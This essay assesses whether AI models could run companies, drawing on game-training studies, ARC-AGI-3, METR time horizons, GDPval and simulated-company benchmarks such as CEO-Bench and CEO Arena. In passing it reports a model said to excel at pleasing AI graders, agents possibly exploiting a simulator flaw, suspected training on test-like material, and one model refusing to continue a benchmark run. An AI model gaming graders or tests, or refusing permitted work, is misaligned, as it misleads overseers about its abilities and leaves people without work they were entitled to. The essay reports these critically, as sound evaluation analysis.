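Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to habits of reasoning. For example, a poker player who works through what happens if she folds and what happens if she calls is analysing case by case, which also helps with equations. A language model they used to look for such habits found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions from late in training. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, as we would expect if the model used it only where it was relevant.

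But the gain depended heavily on how much training a model had already had. A model that had learned to follow instructions gained 2.0 points, and one that had learned to reason at length gained 1.4. At first, the pretrained model also lost more often at noughts and crosses and at poker than a program that moved at random, and it won only 0.2% of the time at a dice game it had not practised. After training in any of the three games, even noughts and crosses, it won the dice game more than 97% of the time, and so did an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. Much of what the pretrained model learned was probably how to take part in a game at all.

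The negotiation results are the most relevant to an executive's job, and they are weak. Against one of Google's models, the agent trained on all three games won 33% of negotiations, while the ordinary instruction-trained model won 46%.

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tried to repeat the work by running the published code from Liu, Yu and colleagues on the same four-billion-weight model. On one set of competition problems, the model's score fell from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu, Yu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The set is small, so the fall amounts to two problems, but the improvement is less dependable than it first appeared.

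Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning reinforces local tricks as well as general methods. Knowing that "King beats Queen" helps only in poker, while listing the cases and working out the value of each helps in many tasks. They had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game for how abstract it was and whether it developed from turn to turn, and used the grades to adjust the reward. The model then scored 60% on the same problems, and its score on a programming test rose by about 10 points. This may be a better way to train for transfer, but some of the improvement could be due to GPT-4, whose grades were in effect teaching a much weaker model how to think.

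### Training across very many worlds

Five worlds, or three games, may be too few. DeepMind tried many more in XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games for simulated players. According to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the final agents had practised about 3.4 million different tasks in 4,000 worlds. They could make some progress at nearly all the games DeepMind had kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. When an agent had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until something worked.

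Those agents were not language models, and every world in XLand had the same physics, controls and kinds of object. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) went further by training one agent in seven commercial video games and three research environments. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that watches the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning.

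Gemini had learned a lot about video games in pretraining, but this knowledge was nearly useless until Gemini was also trained to act. Without that additional training, a small version succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and a larger one at 7.0%, even though the team worked hard on the instructions. SIMA 2, which had this training, came close to experienced human players in the games it had trained on.

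The team also tested the agent on two games it had never practised: Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 of the 50 kinds the team tried, compared with two kinds for its predecessor. On their first attempts, people who were used to video games but new to these two succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team says the agent's first attempts are approaching that level, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people failed mostly by running out of time and the agent failed mostly by exploring poorly.

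For the human scores, the team had to use people's first attempts, because after two or three tasks the players had worked out the game and no longer counted as beginners. The comparison is therefore with people at their worst. Similarly, an agent that matched a new chief executive on her first morning could be far behind her by the end of the week.

The training made Gemini worse at some other tasks, even though the team mixed in ordinary text and images to preserve its existing abilities. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on programming, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science. The team considers these losses modest. They are modest for a game-playing companion, but a company might not want an AI executive that became worse at mathematics while learning to navigate its surroundings.

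### Learning during the task

Running an unusual company would require the kind of learning the human players did after their second or third task. Whether a model can do this through in-context learning depends on its training.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed this with small transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each problem had a hidden rule for turning inputs into outputs, and the model had to predict the next output from some examples. Suppose the only rules in training were "multiply by 3" and "multiply by 5". A model could do well by working out which of the two applied. On a new problem where the rule was "multiply by 7", that model would multiply by 5, the nearest rule from training.

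Models trained on few rules memorised them. Above a threshold, which was tens of thousands of rules in the main experiment, memorising was no longer the easier solution, and the models began to estimate the rule from the examples. They could then handle rules that were new to them. The threshold can't be applied to companies, since all of these rules were of one simple kind. But the result suggests that an agent trained on a few dozen simulated firms might learn to recognise which of them it was in, and treat a new firm as the one it most resembled.

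*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports a similar result on a larger scale for AdA, DeepMind's successor to the XLand agents. AdA had several tries at each unfamiliar task and could remember earlier ones, but its weights did not change. Training rewarded it for improving from one try to the next, so it learned to experiment first and then use what it found. It adapted to tasks it had not practised about as quickly as people did. An agent trained this way might be good at small experiments with prices or suppliers.

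Language-model agents usually keep their experience in written notes. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues let models carry a file of notes from one problem to the next. One task was to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it found a short program that solved such puzzles and wrote it down. This task is ideal for notes because the same program solves every later puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its score on competition mathematics and gained about 9% on graduate-level science questions, which have less in common with one another.

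Notes can also get worse as they accumulate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrote its whole file of notes while working with simulated everyday apps. When the file had grown to about 18,000 tokens, the agent was succeeding 66.7% of the time. At the next rewrite it cut the file to 122 tokens, and its success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had with no notes. Adding and correcting short entries, without rewriting the rest, avoided the problem. A company's history is much longer than this file, and an executive who summarised it badly might never discover what the summary left out.

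SIMA 2 can also learn by changing its weights, which is closer to what people debating continual learning have in mind. In ASKA, one copy of Gemini proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and a second copy of Gemini scored recordings of the attempts out of 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on these scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its average score rose over several rounds until it passed the threshold for success, and on some tasks it did better than the human recordings used for comparison.

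No person had to demonstrate the new game, which is encouraging. But a model couldn't check from a recording whether a reorganisation had worked, the way it can check whether somebody has put out a campfire.

### From small worlds to an organisation

These experiments suggest training an AI executive in many simulated organisations that differ in more than their products. In some, the reports it received would be late, wrong or full of irrelevant detail, and the agent would have to find out whom to ask and what it was allowed to decide. It would reason in writing and be rewarded both for learning how each organisation worked and for making profits. The developer would keep several organisations out of training and use them as the test. The evidence for using so much variety comes mainly from XLand, AdA and the small transformers, since the studies of language-model agents used no more than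 ten training environments and found modest effects. Most of those language-model agents were also far smaller than the leading models.

Building such organisations would be much harder than building more shops and kitchens. Xi and colleagues stopped their agents after 20 turns, and Liu, Guan and colleagues allowed at most 50. Each attempt also began with a stated goal, and the environment reset afterwards.

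The largest gap between these environments and an executive's job is that almost nothing in them makes its own decisions. The objects in ALFWorld can't lose trust in the agent because of its past actions. The negotiation game in *SPIRAL* does have another party, but it is zero-sum, and neither side has to deal with the other after it ends. An executive who outwits a supplier may still depend solely on that supplier six months later.

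## Tests of leading models on unfamiliar tasks

Leading commercial models have had far more varied training than the small agents in most of those experiments, so they may cope better with unfamiliar work. Outsiders can't retrain these models to find out what caused a result, but they can test them on tasks the models have never practised, as far as anyone outside the developer knows.

### Games without instructions

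ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to discover what each key does and how to win. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that players could not rely on knowledge from elsewhere.

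To check the difficulty, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each game the first time they saw it, though a typical person would not finish them all.

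An agent's score on a level depends on how many moves it needs:

level score = (human moves ÷ agent's moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed that level. If that figure is 10 and the agent takes 20 moves, the agent scores 25%. If the agent takes 50, the point at which ARC Prize stops the attempt, it scores 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only moves in the game count.

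People who failed a level don't affect the human figure, so the average person would score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games. The standard was even higher at launch, when ARC Prize compared agents with the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

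### From under 1% to almost everything

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists later scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and, with a different harness, 99.9%. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported both figures in late October.

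ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had already found that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without these changes, the model had to work out each game afresh after every move and eventually could no longer see its early moves.

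The higher score seems the fairer measure of what Astra can do, since a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. But a harness can inflate a score. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter is acceptable by that standard. However, its 99.9% can't be compared with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake.

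With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. In these games, retaining what it had already worked out helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. This is relevant to the debate over whether notes can replace learning on the job, but people typically spent about seven minutes on a game, whereas a company's notes would have to cover years.

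Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning faster than models even after models could finish the games. The result is the best evidence so far against Sutskever's claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people, at least for problems of this kind. Astra cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

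Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. Astra seems to have recombined skills from programming and mathematics and applied them to a problem outside both fields.

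The games are unfamiliar, but they are more orderly than an executive's work. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, so the same key in the same position always does the same thing, and a player who wins finds out at once. An executive who cuts prices twice may get different results and never learn why.

### Whether the models had practised

Astra's score is evidence of transfer only if Astra had not been trained on very similar games, and outsiders can't tell whether it had. The 25 public games show the format, so a developer could have a model invent and solve thousands of similar games, then use the successful attempts as training data. The developer could also buy training environments from specialist companies, a trade TechCrunch described in *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025).

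The foundation thinks something like this happened to its two earlier tests, which were puzzles about coloured grids with each colour written as a number. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it didn't tell the model the name of the test or which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning used the correct colours. This suggests the training data contained plenty of material from the tests, whether or not Google intended it.

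For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to be unlike the public ones. It also checked for games that were too similar by testing whether one program could solve two of them while being much shorter than two separate solutions. These precautions make it hard to memorise answers, but developers can still train their models on other games of the same kind. To test commercial models, ARC Prize also has to send half of the private games through the developers' own systems, which carries a small risk of a leak.

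The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with those on Witness, an unrelated, private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness. The model stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but the Witness results can't establish what Anthropic used for training, and Anthropic has not explained the improvement.

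Testers can also use tasks that appeared after the model's training cutoff. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after that date. But players had spent years writing strategy guides for the first *Slay the Spire*, so the model may have learned relevant strategies from its training data.

These checks can all find signs that a model has practised, but none can prove that it hasn't. An auditor with access to the training data could do better, especially if the test was invented after the model was finished, but would still have to decide how similar a practice game must be to count. Practice might not be a bad sign. DeepMind's AdA learned new tasks quickly because it had practised learning many others, and an AI executive with a general habit of running cheap experiments would be useful however it acquired the habit. The Witness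 result is troubling because Opus 5's advantage seemed to shrink when the rules became unusual, which is when a company would need it most.

### How long a task models can finish

The games take people minutes, but a chief executive's projects take months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models perform as tasks get longer. It has skilled people do each task, records how long they take, and then gives the same task to models several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR fits a curve to the results to find a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means the time people take, and the model may finish much sooner.

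Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that the horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could already do some of METR's hardest tasks. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in spring 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

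METR addressed this in November with much longer tasks, introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, plausible errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

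A horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR measured, which has mostly been software. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons from other tests and found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning problems. Those models are now old, and computer use has improved a great deal since, but a model can have a horizon of a week in one kind of work and only minutes in another.

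The November update adds tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How bad that is depends on how many human proposals the same researchers would reject. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks can't settle how well models judge things in general, but the models did badly at deciding what is worth testing, which is closer to an executive's work than fixing a program is.

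### What a time horizon implies for a longer job

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple way to extrapolate from METR's figures in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a task consists of many steps, failure at any step ruins it, and the chance of failure is the same for every hour of human work the task contains. The chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

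chance of success = 2^(−task length ÷ 50% horizon)

For a model with a 16-hour horizon, a 160-hour task is ten horizons long, so the chance of success is 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand. A model that can do two days of work half the time would therefore almost never complete a month of it. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar. The formula supports his objection, because it implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

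The estimated success rate on long tasks is extremely sensitive to the horizon. If the horizon is now 40 hours, the 160-hour task is four horizons long and its success rate is about 6%. That rate rises to 30% if the true horizon is 2.3 times longer, and falls to about 0.2% if it is 2.3 times shorter. This calculation is therefore too unreliable to use in deciding whether to hire an AI.

The assumption that any failure ruins the task is also too strict for management. Suppose the 160 hours consist of ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and someone checks each stage and has the model redo it if they notice a mistake. If they notice nine mistakes in ten, each stage has about a 91% chance of eventually succeeding, and the whole project about 39%. If they notice only half the mistakes, the project has less than a 2% chance. Many people might notice a company's mistakes, including its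 customers. But this calculation assumes that the model doesn't repeat its mistake on the next attempt, and that the company can try again, which it can do with a sales forecast but not easily with an acquisition.

Figures from real work suggest that success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's formula predicts. According to OpenAI data reported in the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents now complete, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the tasks in the second group are twice as long, the formula predicts only 21% for them. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%, and the formula would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks. One likely reason is that tasks differ in kind as well as length. Watching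 over a long training run may be easier than writing a short but awkward piece of code, so an extra hour doesn't always add the same risk of failure.

These figures also put the 50% horizon for research work at OpenAI at around three hours, much lower than METR's figure of a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this kind of data that charts based on tests greatly overstate what models can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is growing. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Still, we would expect shorter horizons in real work, given METR's own description of its original tasks, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A program could score them all automatically, none involved other agents, and few had penalties for mistakes or required careful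 use of a limited resource. A chief executive's work is the opposite in each of these respects.

### Professional work across occupations

Two tests from 2025 sample a much wider range of jobs. OpenAI's *GDPval* consists of tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's version with the professional's, without knowing which was which. At launch, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported shares of 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

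EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the tests that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, including one labelled "DGPval v2 (internal)". This appears to be a new version of GDPval, and if it is internal, outsiders can't check the results.

The occupations in GDPval include general and operations managers, financial managers and sales managers, but not chief executives. A model that produces better documents than experienced managers has acquired a skill useful to an executive. It is unclear whether that skill transferred from other training, because GDPval has been public since 2025 and developers have a commercial reason to train models on office work.

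The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, found much weaker performance at about the same time. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including architectural drawings, video animation and data analysis, which took them about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5% of the projects. Models of the same generation came close to professionals on the previous test, which had shorter projects and far fewer kinds of file. The 2.5% figure is little evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. The index also leaves out work that needs a team, such as project management, so it can't measure most of what a manager does.

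In both tests, someone had already decided what the task was and what it was for. A GDPval task might be to write a memo on which of two factories to close, based on their accounts. The chief executive has to realise that closing a factory is worth considering, and suspect that one manager's figures are too good. After reading the memo, she has to persuade the board, keep the best engineers from leaving, and notice six months later that the savings are not appearing. An excellent memo helps with only a small part of this, and could do harm if it is so well written that nobody questions the figures.

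According to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but still has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also says it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's summary of the first reactions, so it may be too harsh.

OpenAI's figures on the agents its own researchers use show the same unevenness. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Researchers told the company that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and were better than the agents at judging which directions were promising. One researcher doubted that this advantage would last. Still, when OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the agents,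 the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power.

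## Simulated companies run by models

An agent running a simulated company has to choose its own tasks, unlike a model that is asked to write a memo, and its decisions affect the rest of the run. In CEO-Bench, the agent runs NovaMind, a fictional software company that starts with $1 million, for 500 simulated days. If the company's cash falls below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

The simulation moves forward one week at a time. During each week, the agent can query the database, write programs and change its decisions any number of times. At the end of each week, Chen and colleagues clear the conversation, leaving only the instructions and a memory file that the agent writes. The reason for a price cut last month is therefore lost unless the agent wrote it down.

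### One price rise

Suppose the agent raises the price of a plan from $20 to $24 a month. The figures here are invented, but the steps follow the simulator's published rules. Each customer has a hidden curve that gives the lowest quality they will accept at each price. For one customer, the price rise lifts this minimum from 50 to 58. The quality she experiences depends on the product and on things such as outages, unanswered support requests and how long she has subscribed. It is 55, which was enough at the old price but is too low at the new one.

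NovaMind's cash doesn't change that day. Customers pay about every 30 days and reconsider their plan only when a bill is due. They then compare all the plans, switch if another suits them better, and cancel if none is good enough. If the price goes up just after a customer's bill, the agent won't see that customer cancel for about four weeks.

The simulator also calculates her satisfaction every day, as the quality she experiences minus the quality she requires. That figure drops at once from 5 to −3, but the simulator stores a moving average, because people remember earlier experiences. If yesterday's average has a 90% weight in today's, her stored satisfaction stays above zero for nine days. As it falls, she becomes more likely to contact support and to complain on the simulated social network. Once it is low enough, she starts to damage NovaMind's reputation among similar customers. If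 she cancels, she damages that reputation further, and some of the damage spreads to related groups.

With 1,000 customers on the plan, NovaMind was earning $20,000 a month. At the new price it earns more as long as fewer than 167 of them leave. But reputation multiplies the number of new prospects, so if reputation falls by a tenth, the same advertising brings in a tenth fewer prospects. An agent that checked only the next month's revenue could count the price rise as a success and later fail to identify why its advertising had become less effective.

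Other causes affect the same figures. Some customers cancel at random, the simulated economy goes through cycles, and competitors copy NovaMind and raise the quality that customers expect. In the paper's first version, competitors could copy 20% to 50% of NovaMind's general improvements at a time, but improvements aimed at one group of customers were harder to copy.

The agent could separate some of these causes with an experiment. It could raise the list price for everyone, give one group a $4 discount, and compare that group's cancellations with those of a similar group without the discount. This would take at least one billing period, and the market might have changed by then.

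### How the models did

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. In the revised version of their paper, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best run of any model, finishing with $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million in its best run but went bankrupt in the other two, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $2.4 million. No other model finished with more than the $1 million it started with. A fixed set of rules that used no language model finished with $15.8 million.

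If the two bankruptcies count as zero, Sol's average over three runs is about $3.8 million. A real company gets only one run, so its board should care more about those bankruptcies than about the $11.3 million. A board would also have needed patience during Fable 5's best run. The company's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the model spent on customers and product development that paid off much later.

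Chen and colleagues estimate that NovaMind could in principle finish with about $2.2 billion. They offer this as a rough measure of the remaining room for improvement, not as a strategy an agent could follow. The plan behind the estimate starts every kind of research project on the first day, which would cost $9.2 million, but the company has only $1 million at that point.

The best agents combined their programming skills with knowledge of business. In the experiments for the paper's first version, Opus 4.8 wrote a small simulator of NovaMind's customers on day 77 and used it to forecast the company's cash up to 26 weeks ahead, under assumptions ranging from disastrous to optimistic. GPT-5.5 searched records of past negotiations to work out what large customers would pay.

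Many other models failed at the simpler task of choosing where to advertise. NovaMind has five advertising channels, and each works better for some customers than for others. An agent that chose channels at random would put 20% of its money into the best one. Most models put in a smaller share, although the database recorded where customers had come from.

Chen and colleagues also found that the stronger agents planned more and noticed competitors sooner, but they measured planning by how often an agent wrote "if" and awareness of competitors by when it first wrote "competitor". These measures are too crude to explain why some agents succeeded.

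### Why the scores changed

Early reports of CEO-Bench made the models look better. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported $47.15 million for Fable 5 and placed three models ahead of the rules.

| Final cash in the best run ($ million) | First version of the paper | The Decoder's report | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | not listed | 47.2 | 12.6 |
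| GPT-5.6 Sol | not listed | not listed | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3 | 21.3 | not above 1 |
| Fixed rules | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

The first version of the paper listed ten models, while The Decoder reported fourteen, so the $47 million probably came from results released between the two versions. The figure was doubtful even then, because one of Fable 5's three runs ended when the model refused to continue, and in the other two, Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in its place.

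In the revised version, Opus 4.8's best result is more than 90% lower, while the fixed rules' score is unchanged. With only three runs per model, luck could account for some of the difference. But the leading models' scores all fell, which suggests that the simulator changed.

One possible change is to usage quotas, which limit how much of the product a customer can use on each plan. According to the revised paper, a quota below what a customer needs reduces all of the quality she experiences in proportion, "rather than subtracting a fixed penalty". If the earlier simulator did subtract a fixed penalty, agents could have saved a lot of money by rationing their customers. The fixed rules would have been unaffected if their quotas were generous enough. This is a guess, but if it is roughly right, part of the models' original lead came from a weakness in the simulator.

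### Changing the difficulty

CEO-Bench became much easier when Chen and colleagues weakened the competitors, and easier still when they removed them. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping up with customers' steadily rising expectations, and earlier experience becomes less useful as those expectations rise.

In a shorter test, the researchers told agents to make as much money as possible in 50 days. Only GPT-5.5 made a profit, according to the paper's first version. This result is hard to interpret because a company that starts with no customers has little time to earn back what it spends on finding them. But an agent that recognised this could have spent very little and kept most of its $1 million.

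The results also depended on the harness, the software through which a model acts. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple one for the main tests and compared it with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built mainly for programming. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, and Sol did worse in Codex. Both acted less often in these programming tools, perhaps because the tools' instructions are about software engineering. A company that judged either model by its performance in such a tool could underestimate it as a manager.

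### Eight companies in one market

NovaMind's competitors are part of the simulator's rules. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses other agents as competitors instead. Eight companies sell the same three kinds of product in one market for 500 simulated days. Once a week, each agent sets prices, orders stock, and decides how much to spend on advertising, research, service and capacity, without seeing the other agents' private records.

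Each simulated buyer chooses one company's product or buys nothing. The simulator gives every option an attractiveness *v*, based on such things as price, quality, advertising and past service. The chance that a buyer chooses a particular option is

e^(*v* of that option) ÷ the sum of e^*v* over all options, including buying nothing

Suppose two companies each offer a product with an attractiveness of 1, and buying nothing has an attractiveness of 0. Each company then gets about 42% of the buyers. If one cuts its price enough to raise its attractiveness to 1.5, its share rises to about 55%, and its rival's falls to 33% even though the rival changed nothing.

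Each company starts with cash and stock worth $516,000, and its score is the final value of its cash and stock minus that amount. Yan and colleagues tested eight models and a set of fixed rules. They ran the market once with all eight models, then eight more times, each time replacing a different model with the rules. They repeated these nine runs with three sets of random events, for a total of 27 runs, which gave each model and the rules 24 results.

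| | Average score ($ thousand) | Bankruptcies in 24 runs | Gain over the rules in the same company ($ thousand) | Effect on the seven rivals combined ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 0 | 116 | 350 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 0 | 132 | −221 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 0 | 23 | 134 |
| Fixed rules | −47 | 0 | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 1 | 14 | −98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0 | −53 | 109 |
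| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 3 | −55 | −518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 3 | −327 | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 9 | −460 | −180 |

Astra increased the value of its company by about 23% on average, in a market where two-thirds of the companies lost money. Neither Astra nor Sol went bankrupt. When Yan and colleagues ran one of the three markets twice more, Astra came first both times. Qwen had led the rules but fell slightly behind them in one of those repeats.

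Five of the eight models had lower average scores than the rules. The eight include some cheaper models, and Anthropic's entry was Sonnet 5 instead of Fable 5, so this doesn't show that the best models usually lose. One of the five, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did slightly better than the rules when each ran the same company against the same rivals. The two comparisons can differ because the average scores cover several sets of rivals.

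### Effects on rivals

The last two columns of the table come from a method Yan and colleagues call matched replacement. To measure Astra's effect, they compare a market with all eight models to one in which the fixed rules run Astra's company. The other seven models, their companies and the random events stay the same, but every agent makes its decisions afresh. Astra's private gain is its score minus the rules' score. Its effect on its rivals is the change in the other seven companies' combined score.

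Sol made $132,000 more than the rules would have, but its rivals made $221,000 less, so the market as a whole was worse off. Astra made $116,000 more than the rules would have, and its rivals also did better, by $350,000. The eight companies together still lost money with Astra, but less than when the rules replaced it.

The agents' records offer a possible explanation. Sol spent heavily on advertising and capacity and took more orders, and its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting their own spending. Astra repeatedly trimmed its stock and unused capacity, and its rivals also spent less, saving more than they lost in sales. Yan and colleagues treat these explanations as hypotheses because they did not test them by changing the agents' spending directly.

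Astra's benefit to its rivals is also less certain than the average suggests. In one of the two repeats, they did about $168,000 worse with Astra in the market than with the rules. The benefit also depends on what Astra is compared with. Yan and colleagues ran the same market with Astra's company left on its starting settings and nobody making decisions. Averaged over the three runs of that market, Astra raised its rivals' combined score by $170,000 compared with the rules, but lowered it by $152,000 compared with the unmanaged company. Sol lowered its rivals' combined score by more than $330,000 in both comparisons. However, in one of the three original markets, rivals did better with Sol than with the rules.

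An owner might not mind if an AI executive takes profits from competitors, because that is often part of the job. But how much profit the company makes depends on who runs those competitors. In each of the three markets where language models ran all eight companies, the eight lost money overall. The first company to use a good AI executive might therefore gain much more than the eighth to do so.

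### How the researchers chose the rules

Chen and colleagues chose the fixed rules in CEO-Bench by testing, so the rules were not an ordinary manager's first guess. They designed a simple policy with a few adjustable settings, tried 24 combinations for the full 500 days, and kept the best. The chosen policy sold plans at $12, $25 and $55 and concentrated on one group of customers. While it had enough cash, it spent $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It did not use market research, social media or negotiations with large customers.

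The search used the same random seed as the models' runs, and so the same underlying sequence of chance events. The rule-based policy was in effect the best of 24 attempts at almost the same 500 days, while each model started every run with no memory of its other runs. The policy also placed advertisements using the simulator's own table of which channel works best for each group. The models had to work this out from customer records, and most did it badly.

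Yan and colleagues chose their rules more carefully. They also tried 24 combinations, but used random events that did not appear in the models' tests. The average combination lost about $32,000 and the best made about $72,000, so using the best instead of an average one gained roughly $104,000. The chosen rules then made about $79,000 in three more markets with new random events, which shows that their profit in the first three was not just luck.

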